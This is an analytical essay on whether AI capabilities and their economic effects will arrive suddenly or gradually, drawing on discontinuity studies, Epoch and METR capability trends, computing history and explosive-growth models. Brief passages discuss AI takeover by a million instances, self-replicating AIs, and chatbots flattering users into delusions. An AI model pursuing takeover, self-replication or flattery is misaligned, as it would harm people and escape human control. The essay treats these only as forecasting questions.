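In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere instead looked at 50 technologies that he hoped were a random enough sample. He found big discontinuities much more often than the 5 per cent that others in the debate had suggested. AI Impacts replied that it had investigated seven of the technologies he listed as plausibly having big discontinuities, and had found large, robust jumps in three. The group took this as a sign that Sempere's figure of 32 per cent might be too low.

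But Sempere's list included whole fields, such as robotics, as well as narrow products, such as condoms. A field contains many technologies, any of which might jump, so the rate for a single technology should be considerably lower.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. In the AI Impacts data, 32 per cent of trends had large, robust jumps. These occurred at a rate of only about 0.1 per cent per trend per year, but accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. The yearly rate gives a starting estimate of about 2 per cent for the chance that a given metric will jump in the next 20 years. The 14 per cent is more relevant to how much of the remaining progress towards human-level AI might come in jumps. AI Impacts has seen no argument that justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, but considers the question open (*Likelihood of discontinuous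 progress around the development of AGI*).

The choice of curve and time window can also create or remove a jump. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Records for speed on land contain no jump of ten years if one straight line is fitted to the whole history, but four if several shorter lines are used.

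Critics argue that anyone free to choose the metric can always find one on which an advance looks smooth, so finding one proves nothing. They would rather reason from physics. People could have predicted how powerful nuclear weapons would be by comparing nuclear and chemical energy, but not by studying the history of TNT.

This is a good argument against choosing the metric afterwards. AI Impacts tries to limit the problem by using measures of natural interest and leaving out contrived ones, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Reasoning from first principles would be better where possible, but nobody has a theory of intelligence that predicts what the next model can do, so for AI, trends on metrics chosen in advance are still among the best evidence available.

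### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI Impacts studied two AI trends and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, except for one result four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in recognising images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

The best available metric for AI in general is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many tests, or *benchmarks*, into a single scale of general capability. The units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

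In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the record score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3.0 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6. At the earlier rate, that 6.6-point gain would have taken 2.2 years. It took 0.2 years, which put the record about two years ahead of the earlier trend.

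The result depends heavily on which models define the earlier trend:

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Size of the September 2024 jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Record non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.8 years |
| Record models, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 years |

The middle estimate uses some models that came out after o1-mini, so nobody could have made it at the time. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's score was at the bottom of that range, progress before the jump was faster, and the two-year jump shrinks to about eight months. If it was at the top, there was no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is no earlier rate to measure the jump against.

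All of these estimates are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. At 3.0 points a year, a ten-year jump in September 2024 would have meant a score of about 161, roughly that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. At the current rate of 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, more than three times the whole rise since GPT-4. The lack of a ten-year jump is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in any practical sense.

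The evidence for a change of slope is stronger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the rate rises in April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85 (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines fitted better than one in 90 per cent of resampled versions of the data by one standard measure, and in about 80 per cent by a stricter one. But Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so the data may show a gradual acceleration rather than a sudden change.

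Progress since then has stayed close to a straight line. Epoch AI estimates that the scores of record-setting models rose 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Extending the trend line to that date gives 165.3, with a range of 162 to 171, so Astra's score was a little above the trend but not a jump.

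Many people attribute the faster rate to reasoning models, and the timing roughly fits. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the length of the tasks models can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow faster around February or March 2024. The first reasoning models came out about six months later.

The acceleration may not apply to all abilities either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four metrics. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such work, which might explain the difference. But the benchmark also has too little early data to detect a change reliably.

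### Why benchmarks fill up so quickly

Scores on single benchmarks look much more like jumps. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 to about 98 per cent in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, the best score under the standard test conditions rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 63 per cent in September.

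Steady progress can produce results like these. Epoch AI models the expected score on each benchmark with an S-shaped *logistic* curve, which we can write as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability on the index, *D* is the capability needed to score 50 per cent, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. Suppose *a* is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, and capability rises by 14 points a year. When the best model is 8 points below *D*, it scores less than 1 per cent. Seven months later the best model scores 50 per cent, and seven months after that it scores over 99 per cent, although capability has risen at the same rate throughout.

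Benchmark scores can rise steeply because many problems, like many cyberattacks, require every step to succeed. On problems with 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 99 per cent raises the share solved from about 1 to 82 per cent. Benchmark designers also tend to choose problems that current models fail, so scores on new benchmarks often start near zero, whatever the models can do on other tasks.

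Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43, so the scores of 5 and 98 per cent come from slightly different tests. On ARC-AGI-3, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with another.

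A rapid rise on one benchmark could still reflect a real jump in one ability. To tell whether models have jumped in general, we need to check whether many other scores rose unexpectedly at the same time. That did not happen in 2026, when each new record on the Epoch index was within about two points of the trend line. But because the index combines many benchmarks, it could hide a jump in one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers. It also becomes less precise when the best models get nearly everything right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI is improving faster than the tests, and that doubts about their reliability are growing.

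AI's effects may jump even if its ability rises smoothly. Self-replicating AIs would begin to multiply once each made more than one lasting replacement on average, much as aeroplanes suddenly took the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing once they had the range. People might see such a threshold coming if they track the abilities it depends on, such as passing identity checks and paying for computing, but they could not tell how close it was from an overall capability score.

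## What progress from calculators to smartphones shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers only a few years, so people often look to the history of computing for a longer record. Within one lifetime, calculating machines that filled rooms gave way to phones that fit in a pocket, and many people conclude that AI will change as much and as fast. *What Past Computing Breakthroughs Teach Us About AI*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, makes this comparison and calls the past "a blueprint".

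Max Roser makes a broader version of the argument in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023). The Wright brothers first flew in 1903 and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later, within many people's lifetimes. Roser expects to live to see technologies that now seem unimaginable.

But someone who made the same argument about flight in 1969 would have been badly wrong. Airliners today cruise no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. People compare AI with computing partly because computing kept improving, so it is a poor guide to how long progress usually lasts.

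### How far computing has come

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compares machines with a person using pencil and paper. One unit of computing power is the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. The table gives the median machine of each period.

| Period | Computing power (by hand = 1) | Cost of a million units, in 2006 dollars |
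|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,700 | $26 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | $0.03 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | $0.00005 |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | $0.0000000001 |

From 1850 to 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, nearly all of it after a sharp break around 1944. Until then, calculating machines had improved by about 3 per cent a year, roughly as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan. By the end of the century, the cost of computing was halving about once a year. Nordhaus warns that the figures from before 1945 could contain large errors, but even a tenfold error would be small beside a fall of this size.

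The best-known description of this progress is *Moore's law*, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in 1965. At that rate, the number doubles 25 times in fifty years, which multiplies it by about 34 million.

Real chips have come fairly close to doubling their transistor count every two years. In 1971 Intel began selling the 4004, a processor it had designed for a Japanese desk calculator, with 2,300 transistors. The main chip in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, from 2023, has 19 billion, about 8 million times as many, which works out to one doubling every 2.3 years. If the doubling had taken exactly two years, the phone's chip would have had eight times as many transistors as it does, so a small error in the doubling time leads to a large error in the transistor count over 50 years.

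### Four quantities that can move separately

Forecasting AI from this record involves four quantities: how much computing a dollar buys, how much machines can do with it, how widely people use them, and how much that use affects the economy. Any one of these can grow quickly while another barely grows.

Even the first is not a single trend. For decades, smaller transistors also used less power, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine ran at 180 million cycles a second in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. Extending that trend for another 20 years gives about 460 billion cycles a second by 2023, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6 billion.

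Manufacturers went on improving chips by giving them more processing cores, which helps with work that splits into parallel parts. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the time taken by a single task improved more slowly after 2005, while the amount of work a chip could do in total kept improving at the old rate until about 2015. Their estimates of how fast the cost of computing fell each year come to:

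| Period | General-purpose processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% |

The 3 per cent is an average over four tests, and the cost rose on one of them. Manufacturers first made graphics processors for video games, but these chips do many simple calculations at once, which happens to suit neural networks. AI therefore avoided much of the slowdown that affected other software.

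What machines can do often grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Weather forecasts, for example, have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade, while the fastest supercomputers became hundreds of times faster. Small errors in the starting data grow so quickly that each extra day takes far more work than the last.

The *Solow paradox* is the gap between rapid progress in computing and slow growth in productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From 1973 to 1995, US output per hour of work grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year, although computer prices fell by a quarter or more each year for much of that time. Growth rose to about 3 per cent for a decade and then fell back to around 1.5 per cent as smartphones and cloud computing spread.

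Some economists think the second slowdown happened because recent digital inventions matter less than earlier inventions such as electricity. Others think the benefits will come once firms have retrained their staff and reorganised their work. Coyle and Hampton see the main barrier to higher productivity as the investment and reorganisation firms need to use computing power, and conclude that a shortage of computing power is not holding productivity back.

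Electrification is the usual example of a delayed benefit, since factories took about 40 years to gain much from it. The economist Paul Krugman agrees that this example helped economists predict the boom of the 1990s, but points to two other episodes that deserve equal weight. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radically new technologies. The boom from information technology ended disappointingly early, so a delay doesn't guarantee a large benefit.

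### "Once possible, soon at scale"

On the If Anyone Builds It page about whether AI would need a whole civilisation, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the history of computing that the hard part is getting a computer to solve a problem at all, and that high volume and speed come soon after. Their first example is calculators. They infer that once AIs were capable enough for a million instances to take over, a million instances would soon be running.

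Four tasks with a long history allow a rough test. The dates in the middle column are a matter of judgement.

| Task | First working demonstration | Good enough to rely on | Cheap and common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1642 | 1880s | 1910s |
| Chess at champion level | 1950s | 1997 | 2009 |
| Taking dictation | 1952 | 1997 | 2011 |
| Driving | 1995 | 2020, in a few places | Not by 2025 |

The history of mechanical arithmetic fits the claim only if we start it late. Blaise Pascal built the oldest surviving calculator in 1642, but Nordhaus estimates that people made fewer than 100 working machines before 1800. Sales grew quickly only after American inventors designed practical keyboard machines in the 1880s. Manufacturers made 6,700 calculators in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. Even then the advantage was modest. In 1909, a clerk with a Burroughs machine added a column of figures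 about six times as fast as a clerk without one. Calculators became enormously faster only with electronics, three centuries after Pascal.

Programs could play a full game of chess by the late 1950s, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. It ran on a specialised supercomputer and examined about 200 million positions a second. Twelve years later, Pocket Fritz 4 ran on a mobile phone and won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Most of the reduction in computation came from better software, so an ability can spread faster than hardware improves.

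In 1952 a machine at Bell Labs could recognise spoken digits, mostly in the voice of one of its designers. A 1990 dictation program cost $9,000 and required a pause after every word. By 1997 people could dictate to a home computer in normal speech, and in 2011 Apple gave its phones a voice assistant that sent the sound to large computers for processing. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the period when only expensive machines could recognise speech well was fairly short, but it took 45 years after the Bell Labs machine to build one that could.

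Driverless cars fit this pattern worst. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98 per cent of a journey across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. Removing the driver entirely took decades more. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By spring 2025 it had about 1,500 cars, in a country with more than 280 million vehicles.

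Copying the driving software costs nothing, but each copy needs a car with expensive sensors, and a mistake can kill someone. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death on the road. By the rule for failure-free tests given earlier, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars had a lower death rate.

In the first three cases, the claim holds once a machine is good enough to rely on, if "soon" can mean 12 to 30 years. For language models, it can mean days. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and could offer it to roughly 700 million weekly users within days because it already had the chips and the users already had phones and computers.

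The argument about a takeover is weaker, because a takeover would involve many tasks, some of which resemble chess, such as finding flaws in software, and some of which resemble driving, such as operating factories. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could use the machines, robots and laboratories that people have already built. But it would still have to take control of them and run them without the years of testing that driverless cars needed.

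### AI's own trends

Researchers measure the pace of AI directly, so we don't have to infer it from calculators. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, compared with 1.4-fold for the number of transistors under Moore's law. At that rate, training compute would grow by a factor of 34 million in under 11 years, rather than the 50 years it would take under Moore's law.

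Under Moore's law, buyers got more transistors for about the same money, whereas developers have increased training compute mainly by spending more. If the cost of graphics processors falls by 28 per cent a year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, so spending has to grow about 3.6-fold a year to keep training compute growing at its current rate. A training run that costs $500 million today would then cost about $300 billion in five years. The growth in training compute will therefore probably slow long before it has lasted 50 years.

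For what AI can do, the measure closest in form to Moore's law is METR's *time horizon*. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models try the same tasks. A model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and a curve describes the decline:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

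Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as *t* grows, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, *h* was about 50 minutes, which is how long a person would need, not how long the model works.

A success rate of 50 per cent is too low for most jobs. If *b* is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about half a minute.

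Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. If the 131-day pace lasted five years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 16,000, from one hour to nearly eight working years. Moore's law gives a factor of about six in the same time.

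But unlike a count of transistors, hours of human work don't measure difficulty in equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. When horizons double quickly, part of the reason may be that models are passing through this easier range.

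The exact horizons are uncertain too. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, many of them in areas that developers deliberately train for. Its main warning was that one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR may also have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, a possible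 bias that would affect the doubling time and remains untested.

Models have also become too capable for the tests to measure reliably. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) said that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success is a matter of judgement.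 METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even wider in real work. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Tests that a computer can mark favour tidy tasks, but most office work is untidy. The data come from two companies over a few months, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than of how it will develop.

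A METR report on Anthropic, also from November, contains a similar gap. Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Yet *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for attributing the acceleration to AI from the public version of the report.

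Computers also helped to design better computers for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up. The work also became harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping to Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. We can't tell from the history of chips whether AI research will become harder at a similar rate.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

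In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal". They accept that AI may improve quickly but argue that people and institutions will determine how fast its effects arrive, as they did with those technologies.

In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan described four stages. The first is invention, when models gain new abilities. In the second, companies turn those abilities into products. In the third, early users learn what the products are good for and how they go wrong. In the fourth, which takes longest, whole industries and sometimes laws adapt. The first factories to adopt electricity gained little from it. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the work.

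Narayanan expects something similar in software. If AI could write a large business program on request, developers would have little reason to sell the same program to thousands of companies and have each adjust its work to fit. They would instead make a separate program for each client, or even for each person. Narayanan thinks this change will take decades, however fast the models improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Kapoor expect rules and institutions to keep the use of AI decades behind its abilities in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They would not make an exception for AI that improves itself, and they think ordinary regulation can deal with the risks.

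They also doubt that anyone can predict the social effects from the technology alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that few people foresaw that chatbots would flatter some users into delusions, and that the wave of AI election manipulation many had predicted did not arrive.

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that recent AI builds on decades-old ideas. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, researchers demonstrated machine learning in the 1950s, and the field moved to statistical methods in the 1990s. According to the article, more data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing made recent systems possible, not a fundamental breakthrough. It also says that AI will probably not match the effect of electricity, and that there will probably be no single moment when everyone agrees that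 general AI has arrived.

The last prediction is probably right, but we can't tell much from the age of the ideas about how sudden their effects will be, as the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic showed. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor that a technology's effects can arrive gradually even if it differs in kind from earlier ones. This is a fair criticism of the label "normal", but it doesn't affect their claim about the pace of adoption.

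### What the adoption figures show

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after its launch, while smartphones took about 16 years to reach their first billion users. The comparison favors AI, because people could open ChatGPT on phones they already had, whereas each new smartphone user had to buy a device.

Firms have been slower. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. Half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in just over three if adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve. At METR's pace of one doubling every 131 days, the tasks that models can complete would have become about 3.6 times as long during those eight months, while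 the share of firms using AI grew by a fifth. This gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although the survey counts small and large firms equally and doesn't measure increases in use within a firm that already uses AI.

One of their examples is less convincing than it looks, because the delay it describes came from the design of the product rather than from people's habits. Narayanan pointed out that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users, had been using reasoning models on a given day, although these models were far more capable. Those figures date from before GPT-5, when users had to choose such a model from a menu. GPT-5 made the choice automatic, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the shares had risen to 7 and 24 per cent.

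Agents could shorten the later stages in the same way if they do a whole job, because a firm then wouldn't need to retrain its staff to use them. But they can't shorten the time a regulator takes to approve a medical device. The gap between commits and finished releases on GitHub suggests that, so far, the human steps limit how fast work gets done even in software.

### What the comparison supports

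The history of computing is good evidence that once machines can do a digital task reliably, the ability to do it will not stay scarce. A government that assumes only a few companies will ever have a dangerous ability should expect to be wrong within years, particularly if the ability needs no special equipment and a failed attempt costs little.

Progress from calculators to smartphones is poor evidence for when a new ability will arrive. Computing got cheaper at a fairly steady rate during the decades when speech recognition and driverless cars fell short of expectations. Trends in AI's own performance are a better guide, but they cover only a few years, depend on rising spending and are measured mostly on tasks that a computer can grade.

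The comparison also doesn't show how soon AI will change the economy, since computers took decades to affect productivity and then did so for only about ten years. The delay is less reassuring about misuse, because attackers can start using a new model sooner than organizations like hospitals, which first have to satisfy regulators, train staff and connect old systems. The attacker who broke into more than 600 network security devices needed only a subscription to use AI.

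## Whether labour that can be copied starts a new era of growth

Computing became trillions of times cheaper, but people still had to decide what each computer should work on, and cheaper computing did not make the population grow faster. The strongest argument that AI differs in kind from earlier technology is that it could remove this limit. A loom, a tractor or a spreadsheet increases what one worker can do, but an AI that could do everything a worker does would be an extra worker, and its owner could get more of them by buying more chips. The supply of labour, which has always depended on births and schooling, would then depend on how many chips factories could make.

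The argument combines a reading of very long-run economic history with a simple model of production, and economists dispute both.

### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that a few *growth modes*, long periods in which output doubles at a characteristic rate, describe the whole record fairly well. The version he prefers has three:

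| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The farming and industrial economies each grew more than a hundred times faster than the kind of economy that came before. If another change of similar size followed, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. A simpler version of the model, in which industrial output doubles every 15 years, gives a next doubling time between 18 days and four years. In a later version of the paper, Hanson suggests that an economy with a doubling time measured in days might appear within a century, but calls the evidence weak.

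Two changes of mode are a very small sample, and the preferred model has not forecast well. It puts the world halfway between farming and industry in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year, but actual growth has been closer to 3 per cent. Hanson's curves also describe the changes of pace without explaining them, so they give no reason to think that AI would cause the next one.

### More people, more ideas

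Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed an explanation for the acceleration. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so a single inventor can benefit everybody. A larger population has more inventors. For most of history better techniques also meant more food, and more food meant more people. In Kremer's model, the growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size *P*:

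growth rate = *g* × *P*

where *g* is a constant. Each time the population doubles, it grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. The population would become infinite after 2,000 years.

As a test, Kremer compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those cut off when the sea rose after the last ice age. The societies that started with more people had faster technological change. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

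In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected that the population would become infinite in 2026, evidently as a joke, according to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. But in most of the world, women began to have fewer children as living standards rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people and the feedback weakened.

The early data may be too poor to show that it ever worked as Kremer describes. The population figures in DeLong (1998), which Hanson used for most of his output series, imply these growth rates:

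| Period | World population, start to end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million to 50 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million to 170 million | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million to 265 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million to 425 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million to 720 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 million to 1.8 billion | 0.61% |
| 1900–1998 | 1.8 billion to 6 billion | 1.2% |

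Growth sped up overall, but between the years 1 and 1000 it was about a third as fast as in the previous thousand years, even though there were far more people.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions how much such figures can support. Many early numbers are guesses, and some come from people who already had a theory of how populations grow, so using them to test such a theory is circular. Errors in the numbers can also change the conclusion. In DeLong's figures, the population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, then by 0.061 per cent until 1500. If 50 per cent more people were alive in AD 1 than he assumes, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, and the acceleration disappears.

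In a comment under Garfinkel's post, a researcher who had fitted accelerating curves to the same history defended them but conceded that the data are very bad. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls accelerating growth a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit". Growth was clearly faster in the industrial era than in the farming era. But we can't tell from the record before 1500 whether a steady feedback or a few exceptional events caused the change, so the record only weakly supports predicting another such change.

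The feedback behind past growth is more useful for thinking about AI than the growth curves are. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth accelerated in the past because higher output increased labour, capital and technology together, and that falling birth rates ended this. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly argues that an economy could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years unless birth rates changed radically or machines could replace workers.

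### When output can buy workers

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. *A* is the level of technology, including how well firms organise their work. The exponent *α* is about 0.3 in rich countries.

If *L* can't grow, doubling *K* raises output by only 23 per cent, and multiplying *K* by ten only doubles output, because each worker has more machines than they can put to good use. Each further investment adds less output, and in the long run output per person rises only as fast as *A* improves.

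If AI can do any worker's job, output can be invested in labour as well as machines. Doubling *K* and *L* together doubles *Y*, so each round of investment is as productive as the last, and growth need not slow.

If some of the added workers do research, *A* rises too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an estimate in which *A* eventually rises in proportion to research effort raised to the power 0.32. Doubling all inputs, including research effort, then makes *A* about 25 per cent higher and output 2.5 times as high. Because each doubling of inputs more than doubles output, growth accelerates, as in Kremer's model. Growth would still accelerate if doubling *K* and *L* alone raised output by only a little over 60 per cent, which leaves some room for shortages of land or energy.

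The price of an added worker is mainly the price of the chips. Erdil and Besiroglu also work out how fast output could grow with no improvement in technology at all. Rearranged, their result is approximately

growth per year = 30% × *s* × (150,000 ÷ *c*)^0.7

where *s* is the share of output that society invests and *c* is the cost in dollars of enough hardware to do one person's work. If a worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, *c* is about $15,000. At an investment rate of 20 per cent, the economy would grow by 30 per cent a year.

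Growth of 30 per cent a year is ten times the usual rate and the conventional threshold for *explosive growth*. At 3 per cent a year, as Davidson notes, the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30 per cent, it would double every two to three years.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a worker. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, growth would be only 6 per cent a year at the same chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu expect those prices to halve about every 2.5 years, which would make up the difference in roughly eight years. They leave out the cost of the robots that physical jobs would need and the effect of so much demand on chip prices.

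A less obvious problem is who would use the output. When the human population doubles, the economy can double by producing the same things for twice as many people. AI workers don't need houses or haircuts, so the extra output has to be something the existing population wants. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes very fast growth harder if AI can't improve technology, but they reply that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest people would multiply its output many times without any new inventions.

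Land and energy would eventually limit growth. By one set of estimates, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover less than 2 per cent of habitable land. That leaves room for the economy to become dozens of times larger.

### The work that still needs people

All of this assumes that AI can do the whole of *L*. The main objection is that it may do most work and still leave some to people. Suppose nine tenths of tasks go to AI, one tenth still need a person, and extra work of one kind is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula for output is then

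*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ *X* + 0.1 ÷ *H*)

where *X* is the amount of AI work and *H* the amount of human work. Both start at 1, so output does too. If *H* stays at 1, this is Amdahl's law again, with *X* in place of the speed-up, and more AI work has this effect:

| AI work (*X*) | Output (*Y*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | 10 |

The first ten copies of the AI workforce raise output fivefold, while going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds less than a tenth. Economists call the remaining human tasks *weak links* because each limits total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986, however good its other parts were.

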